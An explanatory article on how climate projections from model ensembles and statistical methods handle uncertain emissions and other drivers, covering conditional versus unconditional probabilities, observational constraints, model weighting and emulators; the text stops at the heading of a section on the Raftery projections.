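# Climate projections from model ensembles and statistical forecasts given a forcing path: how each handles uncertain drivers

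## What a climate probability is conditional on

Climate projections are estimates of how temperature, sea ice, sea level and other features of the climate will change over the coming decades. Some scientists make them by collecting the results of many runs of physical climate models, computer programs that solve equations for the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Others fit statistical models to past observations and extend the fitted relationship forward. In both cases, future warming depends on things that nobody knows in advance, mainly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. A forecaster can give probabilities for one assumed course of emissions, or can assign probabilities to many courses and average over them, and these two procedures give different numbers for what sounds like the same event.

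One example is the chance that the world in 2100 will be more than 2 °C warmer than in 1850–1900, the usual stand-in for the pre-industrial climate. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected warming under five emissions scenarios. The results below come from its *Summary for Policymakers*. Temperatures are 20-year averages, and a "very likely" range has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

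| Scenario | CO₂ emissions | Warming in 2081–2100, best estimate and very likely range | Passing 2 °C during the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Net zero around mid-century | 1.4 °C (1.0 to 1.8) | Extremely unlikely |
| SSP1-2.6 | Net zero after mid-century | 1.8 °C (1.3 to 2.4) | Unlikely |
| SSP2-4.5 | Near current levels until mid-century | 2.7 °C (2.1 to 3.5) | Extremely likely |
| SSP3-7.0 | Roughly double by 2100 | 3.6 °C (2.8 to 4.6) | Would happen |
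| SSP5-8.5 | Roughly double by 2050 | 4.4 °C (3.3 to 5.7) | Would happen |

In the IPCC's vocabulary, "extremely unlikely" means a probability of at most 5%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "extremely likely" at least 95%. The chance of passing 2 °C therefore ranges from at most 5% to at least 95%, depending on the scenario. None of these is an overall probability, because the IPCC did not assess how likely each scenario is. In slides for a side event at the June 2023 UN climate meeting, the IPCC (2023) wrote, "The likelihood of an individual scenario cannot be defined". A single figure requires assigning probabilities to the scenarios. Venmans and Carr (2022), in *The unconditional probability distribution of future emissions and temperatures*, did this for seven scenarios and estimated a chance of about 61% that average warming over 2081–2100 will exceed 2 °C.

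### Drivers, forcing and scenario names

A driver is anything outside the modelled climate system that causes it to change. Drivers include greenhouse gas emissions, volcanic eruptions, changes in sunlight, and aerosols, which are fine airborne particles that mostly cool the planet. Drivers change the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off to space. Forcing is the size of that change, in watts per square metre.

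Even past forcing is an estimate. *Summary for Policymakers*, the IPCC summary drafted by Allan, Arias and colleagues, puts human-caused forcing in 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre relative to 1750, with a range of 1.96 to 3.48. Aerosols account for much of that uncertainty. The summary estimates that by 2010–2019 greenhouse gases had warmed the surface by 1.0 to 2.0 °C, while other human drivers, mainly aerosols, had cooled it by 0.0 to 0.8 °C.

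An emissions path is one assumed future course of emissions. The best-known paths have labels that include their forcing late in the century. Among the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), for example, RCP4.5 leads to about 4.5 watts per square metre. The newer labels add a Shared Socio-economic Pathway (SSP), a storyline about population, growth and policy. SSP2-4.5 combines the second storyline with a forcing of about 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100. The label specifies the forcing but not the resulting warming, so the table gives SSP2-4.5 a warming range 1.4 °C wide.

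The scenarios in the IPCC's projections also fix solar activity and a background level of volcanic forcing, so none of the five rows of the table covers a very large eruption. Two forecasts under the same scenario may differ only because one treats the carbon cycle as part of the climate system and the other treats it as part of the driver. If modellers start from emissions, their models must calculate how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, and uncertainty about that amount widens the range of warming. Starting from concentrations fixes the amount in advance, which makes the range narrower.

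### What stays uncertain when the drivers are fixed

Even if forecasters knew the true emissions for the rest of the century, they would still not know the temperature in 2100, for two reasons. The first is response uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate reacts to a given forcing. The IPCC's best estimate of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The second is internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces by itself, such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Internal variability can move the global temperature of a single year by about 0.25 °C either way.

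Climate scientists use ensembles, which are collections of model runs, to study both internal variability and uncertainty in the climate's response to its drivers. When one model is run under identical drivers from slightly different starting conditions, the runs diverge only because of internal variability. A multi-model ensemble runs different models under the same drivers, so its spread also includes differences in how the models respond. The main source of such ensembles is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling groups around the world run their models on shared inputs. Its fifth round used the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), and its sixth used the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs).

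Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, estimated how much each source of uncertainty contributes. They fitted a smooth curve to each of 45 simulations, from 15 models run under three emissions scenarios. They estimated internal variability from the deviations around these curves, and response uncertainty, which they call model uncertainty, from the spread between the models' curves within each scenario. They calculated scenario uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the drivers, as the variance of the three scenarios' multi-model averages.

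Each source's share of the uncertainty changes as projections extend further ahead. For regional temperatures one decade ahead, Hawkins and Sutton attributed 40–60% of the uncertainty in most regions to internal variability. Four decades ahead, differences between models dominated almost everywhere, and by the ninth decade differences between scenarios dominated over much of the globe. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with newer models and seven large single-model ensembles in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. They found that the scenario becomes the largest source of uncertainty in global temperature by about mid-century.

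The IPCC's best estimates of warming show the same pattern. For 2021–2040, they lie between 1.5 and 1.6 °C under all five emissions scenarios, but for 2081–2100 they range from 1.4 to 4.4 °C. A wrong assumption about emissions therefore adds little error to a forecast for a decade ahead but can add a lot to one for 2100.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a probability distribution for the outcome given one stated path of the drivers. An unconditional forecast also averages over the possible paths. Which one is useful depends on the decision. A government that wants to know what an emissions cut would achieve needs two conditional forecasts, one with the cut and one without. Venmans and Carr consider an engineer who must decide today how high to build a dyke that will stand for more than 50 years. The engineer needs an unconditional forecast because he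 or she does not choose the world's emissions.

The labels "projection", "prediction" and "forecast" don't reliably show whether a climate probability is conditional on a scenario. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the IPCC's 2021 report, defines a "projection" as the simulated response to a scenario, and a "prediction" or "forecast" as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. By those definitions, the IPCC's warming ranges are projections, so they are conditional on a scenario. They become unconditional only when someone weights the scenarios or forecasts the emissions. But Hawkins and Sutton call their scenario runs "predictions" throughout, and many newspapers would call them forecasts.

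Some labels include a conditional probability. In its online glossary the IPCC (2026) defines a "1.5 °C pathway" as one that gives roughly a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of warming staying below 1.5 °C, or returning to it by around 2100. That chance assumes the world follows the pathway, and the definition doesn't give the probability that it will. The label "natural variability" can also mislead. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) separates it into internal and external components, and the external component includes the response to volcanoes and the sun, which are drivers.

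It helps to keep two distinctions apart: how the forecaster represents the climate, and how the forecaster treats the drivers.

| | Given one driver path | Averaged over driver paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Model ensemble** | Many climate models run under SSP2-4.5 | Ranges for several scenarios, each with a probability attached, as in Venmans and Carr |
| **Statistical model** | Sea level calculated from an assumed future temperature | Emissions and temperature forecast together from past data |

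A climate probability can be conditional or unconditional whether it comes from an ensemble or a statistical model. For example, the IPCC's glossary describes "semi-empirical" sea-level models, which use a formula fitted to past data to calculate future sea level from future temperature or forcing. These models are statistical, but their projections are fully conditional because someone has to supply the temperature or forcing.

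Statistical forecasters have a third option that climate modellers lack, which is to leave the drivers out and extend a line fitted to past temperatures. The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming did this when it extrapolated recent warming linearly and projected that warming would reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052. This kind of forecast is hard to class as either conditional or unconditional. It holds only if the drivers keep changing much as they did in the years used to fit the trend, but it doesn't require a scenario.

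A probability can also be only partly unconditional. Venmans and Carr average over emissions, so their 61% is not conditional on a particular emissions path. It is still conditional on nothing like a very large eruption happening, because they start from the IPCC's warming ranges and so adopt its treatment of volcanoes.

### How to average over the paths

Two rules of probability connect the conditional forecasts to the unconditional one. The first is the law of total probability. To get the overall chance of passing a threshold, multiply the chance under each path by the probability of that path, and add up:

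P(warming > 2 °C) = Σ P(path) × P(warming > 2 °C, given the path)

The second is the law of total variance, which does the same for the width of the forecast:

total variance = average variance within the paths + variance of the path means

The average variance within paths comes from response uncertainty and internal variability. Hawkins and Sutton call the variance of the path means scenario uncertainty. The law of total variance is exact as long as both terms use the same weights and the average covers every path. Lehner and colleagues took the spread between models from the highest-emissions scenario alone. That spread is typically slightly smaller in lower-emissions scenarios, so their sum is an approximation, as they point out.

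An invented example shows how much the averaging matters. Suppose there are three possible emissions paths, and under each one warming in 2100 is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C.

| Path | Mean warming | Chance of passing 2 °C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8 °C | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 2.2 °C | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| High | 3.0 °C | 1.00 | 0.1 |

The chance of exceeding 2 °C on each path follows from the distance between the path's mean and that threshold. On the low path, 2 °C is 0.2 °C above the mean, or two thirds of a standard deviation, and about a quarter of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.00, or 0.62 using the unrounded chances.

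Suppose another forecaster declines to judge the paths and averages the three chances, getting 0.67. This implicitly gives each path a probability of one third, including the high path, to which the first forecaster gave one tenth. Lehner and colleagues warn against treating real scenarios this way. The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, but that does not make them equally likely, and their average is not a best estimate.

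A third forecaster accepts the weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 but uses a single normal distribution, centred on the weighted mean warming of 2.16 °C, with the same spread of 0.3 °C. This gives a chance of 0.70. The weights and the mean are right, but the distribution leaves out the uncertainty about the path. The variance within the paths is 0.09 and the variance of the path means is 0.11, so the forecaster omits more than half of the total variance of 0.20. The true standard deviation is about 0.45 °C.

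The shortcut's answer is too high because the high path raises the mean a good deal but can add no more than its own weight to the chance of passing 2 °C. The probability of passing 2 °C on that path cannot exceed 1, however warm the path is. Raising the high path from 3.0 to 4.0 °C leaves the correct answer at 0.62 but increases the shortcut's answer to 0.81.

At a higher threshold the error reverses and becomes far more serious. In this example, the correct chance of passing 3 °C is about 0.05, nearly all of it from the high path, but the shortcut of using the average path gives 0.003. A dyke builder who relied on the shortcut would underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes about twentyfold.

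The apparent size of scenario uncertainty also depends on the weights. The paths account for 55% of the total variance with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and 73% with equal weights. Hawkins and Sutton weighted their three scenarios equally, as one must without probabilities for them. Their finding that scenarios dominate the uncertainty late in the century probably holds, since the scenarios diverge so widely by then, but the exact percentages depend on which scenarios are included and how they are weighted.

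### Checking a forecast against what happened

Coverage, a common way to score probabilities, is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. About ninety of a hundred 90% intervals should contain the outcome, and if fewer do, the forecaster is overconfident. Coverage alone is easy to satisfy, since an interval from 0 to 10 °C will contain almost anything, so the width of the intervals also matters.

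The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, applies to events that either happen or do not. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. With the forecasts of 0.62 and 0.70 from the example:

- Warming passes 2 °C: (0.62 − 1)² = 0.14 and (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09.
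- Warming stays below 2 °C: (0.62 − 0)² = 0.38 and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49.

If warming passes 2 °C, the forecaster who took the shortcut gets the better score. The correct calculation does better only on average over many cases, and by a small margin. If the true chance is 0.62, its average score is 0.236, against 0.242 for the shortcut (lower is better). Weather forecasters have many cases because they get a new outcome every day, but a forecast for 2100 will have only one. Venmans and Carr also make this comparison, noting that weather forecasters can check their intervals against the observed weather, while climate models "try to predict a world that has never existed".

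The spread of an ensemble also does not establish how accurate it is, because the models can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. Hawkins and Sutton stress that they measured the variance of model predictions, not of prediction errors, and that weather research has rarely found a simple relationship between the two.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to test. If emissions follow the middle path of the example, the forecast of 0.75 can be scored against the outcome, but the forecasts for the low and high paths never can be, because the conditions they assume did not occur. In practice, real emissions match none of the published paths exactly, so strictly speaking no conditional forecast can be tested.

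Researchers can rerun an old forecasting model, unchanged, with the emissions, eruptions and sunlight that actually occurred instead of those originally assumed, and compare the new output with the observed temperature. This tests the model's response to the drivers separately from the assumptions about them.

Separating errors in the emissions assumption from errors in the climate model matters because the two can cancel. Suppose the unconditional forecast had a mean of 2.16 °C, emissions then followed the high path, and the world warmed by 2.6 °C. The forecast was 0.44 °C too low, which suggests that the model underestimates warming. But the same model gives 3.0 °C when rerun with the high path, which is 0.4 °C too high. The higher-than-expected emissions account for a 0.84 °C shortfall in the original forecast, and the model's overly strong response (or a run of cool years) offset nearly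 half of it. Someone who looked only at the original forecast would correct the model in the wrong direction.

Such a test is out-of-sample only if the observations are new to the model. Hawkins and Sutton, for instance, gave more weight to models that had reproduced the observed warming up to the year 2000, so that warming can no longer serve as evidence for their weighted ensemble. The test also relies on estimates of the realised forcing. Because aerosol cooling is uncertain by as much as 0.8 °C, a researcher has considerable room to choose a forcing history that makes an old model look right. The test carries most weight when the driver estimates come from people who did not choose them to match the temperature record.

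## Climate-model ensembles under one emissions path

Most published chances of passing a temperature threshold under a named scenario start from a few dozen model runs. The IPCC's *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the 2021 report, follows the usual procedure for the CMIP6 models:

1. Modelling groups run their models on the same inputs, which are the observed drivers up to 2014 and one scenario's drivers from then to 2100.
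2. Analysts take one run from each model. For SSP2-4.5 this gave 33 runs.
3. From each run they subtract its own average over a baseline period, here 1995–2014. The remainder, called an anomaly, is the warming since the baseline.
4. They describe the spread across the runs, usually by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

One of two common ways to turn this spread into a probability is to count runs. The IPCC smoothed each run with a 21-year running average and recorded whether it ever passed a given level of warming above 1850–1900. Under SSP2-4.5, 97% of the runs passed 2 °C, 54% passed 3 °C and 9% passed 4 °C. Such counts can rest on very few models. Under the lowest scenario, SSP1-1.9, four of 11 runs (36%) passed 2 °C, so each run changes the result by about nine percentage points.

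The other way is to fit a distribution. The SSP2-4.5 runs have a mean warming of 2.9 °C in 2081–2100 and a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. A normal distribution with that mean and width gives a 94% chance that the average for those 20 years exceeds 2 °C. But by default the IPCC treats the models' 5–95% range as a "likely" range, covering only the 17th to 83rd percentiles of possible outcomes, to allow for sources of uncertainty that the models leave out. Widening the normal distribution accordingly lowers the chance to 82%. The same simulations can therefore give 97%, 94% or 82%, although the 97% is for a slightly different event, a crossing at any time in the century.

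The width of the projected range also depends on the baseline. The SSP2-4.5 runs warm by 0.4 to 1.2 °C by 2021–2040 relative to 1995–2014. Relative to 1850–1900, the range is 1.0 to 2.3 °C, which is more than 50% wider because it includes the models' disagreement about how much the world had already warmed. Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022), in *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, object to anomaly ranges because their width depends on an arbitrary choice of years and observations serve only to shift the whole set of curves up or down.

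### Why the spread is not a sample

Modelling groups contributed the models they had, and climate scientists call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Because the models were not drawn at random from a defined population of possible models, nobody can calculate the ensemble's likely sampling error, as a pollster can for a random sample of voters.

Some of these models share code, because a group may submit several versions of one model and different groups may use the same atmosphere or ocean component. Such models may agree because of the shared code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models built separately. Counting them as separate models seems to have little effect on projections of global temperature. The IPCC reports that when researchers resampled the CMIP5 models, counting any two with a common atmosphere or ocean component as one, the mean and range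 of warming changed by much less than 0.1 °C. The same resampling substantially changed how much the models agreed about El Niño. No equivalent check existed for CMIP6 when the IPCC wrote its report.

Groups also contribute different numbers of runs. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, used 51 simulations from 37 CMIP6 models. Four came from one model, GISS-E2-1-G, and most of the other models supplied one each. Weighting every simulation equally would give GISS-E2-1-G four times the weight of a model with one run. Using one run per model avoids this, but it leaves each model's response mixed with the internal variability of that run.

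In CMIP6 the larger problem was that many models warm too fast. A standard measure of this is the transient climate response, the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled. The IPCC puts the real value between 1.2 and 2.4 °C, with at least 90% confidence. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 CMIP6 models. Six are above 2.4 °C, the highest at 2.79 °C, and none is below 1.2 °C. If the models were random draws from the IPCC's distribution, one or two would be above the range and about as many below it.

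CMIP6 projections are warmer than those of CMIP5. The IPCC attributes about half of the increase to more sensitive models and the other half to stronger forcing in scenarios that are nominally the same. Even when models are given identical concentrations and aerosol emissions, they calculate different forcings from them.

### Narrowing the range with observations

The IPCC therefore projected global temperature by averaging two ranges rather than relying on the raw ensemble. One was the average of constrained projections from three publications, which had used the observed temperature record to narrow the CMIP6 range. The other came from an emulator, a very simple climate model whose response the IPCC had set to match its own assessment of climate sensitivity. That assessment drew on physical understanding, the instrumental record and evidence from ancient climates.

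One way to bring in observations is an emergent constraint, a relationship across models between something measurable today and something in the future. In a recent example, Boardman and colleagues calculated each of their 31 models' rate of warming between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024 and plotted it against the model's warming later in the century under a given scenario. Models that warmed faster in the past also warm more in the future, and the points fall roughly along a line. The line's value at the observed rate of warming is the central estimate for the real world. The range comes from the scatter of models around the line and a smaller uncertainty in the observations.

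Warming in 2081–2100 relative to 1850–1900, with 5–95% ranges:

| Scenario | Runs passing 2 °C | Raw CMIP6 | IPCC, constrained | Boardman and colleagues, data to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | 58% | 2.0 °C (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.4) | 1.7 °C (1.1–2.3) |
| SSP2-4.5 | 97% | 2.9 °C (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 °C (2.1–3.5) | 2.7 °C (1.8–3.5) |
| SSP3-7.0 | 100% | 3.9 °C (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 °C (2.8–4.6) | 3.7 °C (2.6–4.7) |
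| SSP5-8.5 | 100% | 4.8 °C (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 °C (3.3–5.7) | 4.2 °C (3.0–5.5) |

The IPCC's constraints lower the top of each range by 0.4 to 0.9 °C and the bottom by 0.3 °C at most, since most of the conflict with observations comes from the fast-warming models. The narrowing is greater than the difference in widths, because the IPCC calls the constrained ranges "very likely" but would have called the raw ranges only "likely" under its default rule.

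Counting CMIP6 runs under a low scenario gives a much higher chance of passing 2 °C than the IPCC's final assessment does. Under SSP1-2.6, 58% of the runs pass 2 °C, but the IPCC assesses passing it as "unlikely", a chance of at most 33%. Under SSP1-1.9, 36% of the runs pass 2 °C, while the IPCC's assessed chance is at most 5%.

The extremely warm years 2023 and 2024 hardly changed these estimates. Boardman and colleagues estimate the transient climate response at 1.76 °C with data to 2019 and 1.81 °C with data to 2024. But a model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling can reproduce much the same past warming as one with low sensitivity and weak cooling, even though the two would diverge once aerosol emissions fall. More years of data may not quickly fix this weakness in emergent constraints.

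### A statistical model of the models: Sansom and colleagues

An emergent constraint reduces each model to two numbers. Sansom and colleagues instead fitted a small physical model to each climate model's whole temperature series, and then to the real world's. Their small model is an energy-balance model with three stacked boxes, in which heat enters at the top and spreads downwards:

C₁ dT₁/dt = F − k₁T₁ − k₂(T₁ − T₂) + noise

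C₂ dT₂/dt = k₂(T₁ − T₂) − εk₃(T₂ − T₃)

C₃ dT₃/dt = k₃(T₂ − T₃)

T₁ is the surface temperature, and T₂ and T₃ are the temperatures of the deeper boxes, all measured as departures from equilibrium. F is the forcing, and each C is a heat capacity, which sets how slowly a box warms. The term k₁T₁ is the extra heat that a warmer surface loses to space, and k₂ and k₃ control how fast heat moves downward. The factor ε allows the heat loss to space to differ while the deep ocean is still adjusting. The noise term represents internal variability.

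The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is F_C/k₁, where F_C is the forcing from the doubling, because at equilibrium the surface must lose as much extra heat as the forcing supplies. The fitted values of F_C and k₁ differ widely between climate models. For the British model HadGEM2-ES, F_C is 3.20 and k₁ is 0.62, which implies about 5.2 °C of warming. For NASA's GISS-E2-R, they are 4.11 and 1.78, which implies about 2.3 °C.

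The simplest way to use such a box model is to fit it to an experiment in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, then drive it with the concentrations of a scenario. Sansom and colleagues tried this with 16 CMIP5 models, comparing each box model's prediction for the historical period and RCP4.5 with the output of the full climate model it was meant to imitate. The method failed, with many errors beyond six standard deviations, whereas a reliable forecast would have about 95% of them within two. The box models also tended to warm too little, and the shortfall grew through the historical period. Their three linear equations leave out processes such as the loss of reflective sea ice, and parameters that compensate for this in one experiment are wrong for another.

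Because the errors had a common pattern, Sansom and colleagues treated them as an error in the forcing, replacing F in the first equation with F + δ. In each climate model, δ drifts randomly over time around a path that all the models share. The shared path rises to a peak around 2000 and then slowly declines. It measures the box model's error in reproducing the full climate models and does not include those models' own errors relative to reality. A separate term covers past volcanic eruptions.

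Inference from models to the real world relies on exchangeability. A set of models is exchangeable for a forecaster if shuffling their names would not change the forecaster's beliefs about them. The models in a full CMIP archive are not exchangeable because some are near-copies of others, so Sansom and colleagues chose 13 CMIP5 models with few components in common. They assumed that the logarithms of each fitted box model's 13 parameters are drawn jointly from the same multivariate normal distribution, which they estimated from the models.

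They then assumed that the real world's parameters come from the same distribution, with its covariance multiplied by a factor κ². Setting κ above 1 would allow the real world to differ from the models more than they differ from one another. The main results use κ = 1, which treats the Earth as one more climate model. This is a strong assumption, but Sansom and colleagues report that their results were surprisingly insensitive to it. They then updated the distribution with 170 years of observed temperatures and simulated 10,000 futures under RCP4.5, without future volcanic eruptions. The chance of exceeding 2 °C in 2100 is the share of those futures that do so.

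| Method, RCP4.5 | Warming in 2100 and 90% range | Chance above 2 °C in 2100 | Chance above 1.5 °C in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained by observations | 2.2 °C (1.7–2.9) | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| IPCC anomaly method | 2.6 °C (1.8–3.4) | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fitted ensemble, no observations | 2.5 °C (1.6–4.0) | not reported | not reported |

The fall from 0.89 to 0.72 comes entirely from the lower central estimate. Normal distributions with the means and widths in the table reproduce both figures to within about 0.01, so they can be used to estimate the effect of each change separately. Narrowing the range alone, with the centre still at 2.6 °C, would raise the chance to about 0.95. Lowering the centre alone, to 2.2 °C, would reduce it to about 0.66.

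Judging from the range in the last row, the chance of passing 2 °C would be roughly 0.75 to 0.8 without the observations, so the constraint makes only a modest difference at this threshold. It matters far more at 3 °C, where the unconstrained ensemble implies a chance of about 0.25. The constrained chance is below 0.05, because the constrained 90% range ends at 2.9 °C.

Observations narrowed the range of eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide much less than the range of temperatures for 2100. The 90% range for eventual warming is 2.1 to 5.3 °C for the ensemble and 2.1 to 5.1 °C for the real world, as estimated using observations. The historical record rules out many possible temperatures for 2100 but contains little information about how the climate will behave after centuries of adjustment.

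To test the method, Sansom and colleagues treated each of the 13 models in turn as if it were the real world. They gave the method only that model's historical temperatures and compared the resulting projection with the model's simulated future. About 95% of the errors now fell within two standard deviations. This is good evidence that the statistics work if the Earth resembles the models, but the test cannot detect an error that all the models share. The projection may also be too low. Its median warming for 2081–2100, relative to 1986–2005, is 1.5 °C, while the other recent estimates that Sansom and colleagues cite for comparable scenarios are all about 1.8 °C.

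The 0.72 depends on RCP4.5 because the shared forcing error comes from model runs of that scenario up to 2100. Applying the method to a new emissions path first requires climate-model runs of that path.

### Whether to weight the models

Exchangeability gives every chosen model the same standing in advance. An alternative is to give more weight to models that match observations better. Jiang and colleagues do this with Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's distribution by the probability that the model is the right one.

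For each of the 37 CMIP6 models they fitted a straight line relating temperature to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. They then compared each line with the temperatures observed from 2016 to 2024, and set the weight proportional to

(σ²)^(−n/2)

where σ² is the average squared error, after allowing for the tendency of one year's error to carry over into the next, and n is the number of years, here nine. The formula penalises small differences heavily. A model whose typical error is 10% larger than another's gets only 42% of its weight. The highest weight was 0.11, and seven models received almost none.

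The weighted average warming is 0.58 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a 90% range of 0.37 to 0.79. Jiang and colleagues compare this with the IPCC's 0.45 °C, for which they give a 90% range of 0.27 to 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Those figures are inconsistent, because 0.27 to 0.63 is one standard deviation either side of the mean, which covers only about 68% of a normal distribution. The 90% range would be 0.15 to 0.75. Part of the gap between 0.58 and 0.45 may come from the regression, which attributes all the warming to carbon dioxide even though the simulated temperatures also respond to methane, aerosols and other drivers.

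Jiang and colleagues argue that their weights reduce the role of expert judgement and make the result easier to test. They projected temperatures up to 2024 starting from each year from 2018 to 2021, and found that the observations fell within suitable ranges. This out-of-sample test is small, because the four periods overlap and the longest covers six years. Nine years is also a short record for choosing between models, since El Niño and other internal variability can shift individual years by about as much as the models differ.

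The most worrying problem for users is that the methods disagree on whether to correct projected warming up or down. Jiang and colleagues report more warming than the unweighted CMIP6 models project. Boardman and colleagues, using about 50 years of observations, get less than the raw CMIP6 average, and Sansom and colleagues, using 170 years, get less than the CMIP5 average. All three teams based their corrections on observations, but each chose which observations to use and how to compare the models with them.

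The economist Charles Manski argues in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) that weighting models equally has no compelling justification, and cites the IPCC's statement that no universal, robust method of weighting exists. In earlier work, he, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio proposed giving up combined forecasts altogether. They treat the problem as one of partial identification, which means that the evidence narrows the truth to a set of possibilities but doesn't give probabilities within it. A planner would then choose a policy by minimax regret. A policy's regret under a given model is how much worse it would do than the best policy if that model were right, and the planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

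Suppose there are two climate models and three policies, with the following total costs from emissions cuts and climate damage combined:

| Policy | Cost if the cool model is right | Cost if the hot model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cut | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| Medium cut | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Deep cut | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The lowest achievable cost is 2 if the cool model is right and 7 if the hot one is. The small cut has a regret of 0 under the cool model and 5 under the hot one, and the deep cut has the reverse. The medium cut is never more than 2 worse than the best choice, so a planner using minimax regret would choose it. A planner who minimises expected cost must first assign a probability to the hot model, and would choose the small cut if that probability is below one third, the medium cut if it is between one third and three quarters, and the deep cut if it is higher.

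Manski is right that the weights are assumptions, and the disagreement between the three methods supports this. But minimax regret is also sensitive to fast-warming models. If the planner adds a third, still hotter model under which the three policies cost 30, 20 and 10, the largest regrets become 20, 10 and 5, and the planner switches to the deep cut. That one extreme model determines the choice, however badly it fits the observations. Someone must still decide whether to include it, and leaving it out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

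Bounds can also be too wide to be useful. Under SSP2-4.5, 97% of CMIP6 runs pass 2 °C but at least one does not, so a forecaster who refuses to weight the models can say little more than that warming may or may not pass 2 °C. A probability with stated assumptions is more useful to an engineer or insurer who needs a number. A government choosing between emissions policies can use the minimax-regret calculation to check whether its choice depends on weights that nobody can defend.

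### What emulators add

Full climate models are too slow to run thousands of times, so researchers often use emulators, such as the box model above, which reproduce selected results with much less computing. Emulators let forecasters estimate small probabilities without relying on a handful of runs, and some can handle scenarios that no full climate model has simulated.

*RIME-X v1.0* (Schwind, Perrette and colleagues, 2026) replaces an ensemble's distribution of global warming under a scenario with one from a simple climate model constrained by observations. It uses weighted runs of the larger models only for the distribution of a regional quantity, such as rainfall, at each level of warming. It then combines the two distributions by the law of total probability, averaging over levels of warming instead of emissions paths.

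A model that warms too fast can still help describe a 2 °C world without making that world seem more likely or closer in time. This works for quantities that depend mainly on the level of warming, and less well for those that also depend on the speed or path of warming.

Machine learning can produce far larger samples. Immorlano, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, trained a diffusion model, the kind of system used to generate images, on daily temperature maps from nine CMIP6 climate models. It can generate thousands of maps in minutes. They withheld the future runs of three of the climate models and tested the diffusion model on them. The diffusion model scored 1.05 for MPI-ESM1-2-HR in 2080–2100 on a measure that compares whole distributions with outcomes, where lower is better. A standard statistical emulator scored 3.32. The diffusion model had no consistent advantage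 in predicting averages.

The emulator generates each day independently, so it cannot estimate the chance of a week-long heatwave. A thousand extra samples reduce only the sampling error, because they come from the same nine models and add no evidence about how strongly the real climate responds.

### How the probability moves as uncertainty shrinks

The estimated chance that a fixed emissions path keeps warming below a given limit changes as scientists learn more. This is a problem when governments use that probability as a target. The 2015 Paris Agreement commits them to holding warming "well below" 2 °C, and in policy documents this often means a 66% to 90% chance of staying below 2 °C. Lamboll and Rogelj (2026) argue in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement’s limit of well below 2 °C* that such a target weakens over time.

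In their calculations with a simple climate model called MAGICC, using the scientific knowledge available when governments adopted the agreement, a path with a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C had a median peak warming of 1.54 °C. If warming is roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation is about 0.36 °C. If research and further observations halved this uncertainty without moving the median, the same path would have a more than 99% chance of staying below 2 °C. A government aiming for exactly 90% could then let emissions rise until the median reached 1.77 °C and still report that it was meeting its target. Each further reduction in uncertainty would bring the permitted median warming closer to 2 °C.

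This has already begun on a small scale. Between the IPCC assessments of 2013–2014 and 2021–2022, the median warming that corresponds to a 90% chance rose from 1.54 to 1.57 °C, and the median for a 66% chance rose from 1.83 to 1.85 °C.

Adjusting the emissions path causes the weakening. If emissions stay on the original path, a well-calibrated 90% probability should not drift in any predictable direction. It eventually rises to 100% in nine out of ten cases and falls to zero in the tenth, so its average remains 90%. But if governments raise emissions whenever the news is good, they use up the safety margin in the original 90%.

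Lamboll and Rogelj propose stating the target as a median instead, and calculate that existing interpretations of "well below 2 °C" correspond to median peak warming of 1.65 to 1.8 °C. Narrower uncertainty does not loosen such a limit, but a median contains no information about the extremes. If scientists found that very high warming was more likely than they had thought, the target would tighten only if the median also rose.

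## Forecasting emissions and temperature together: the Raftery projections

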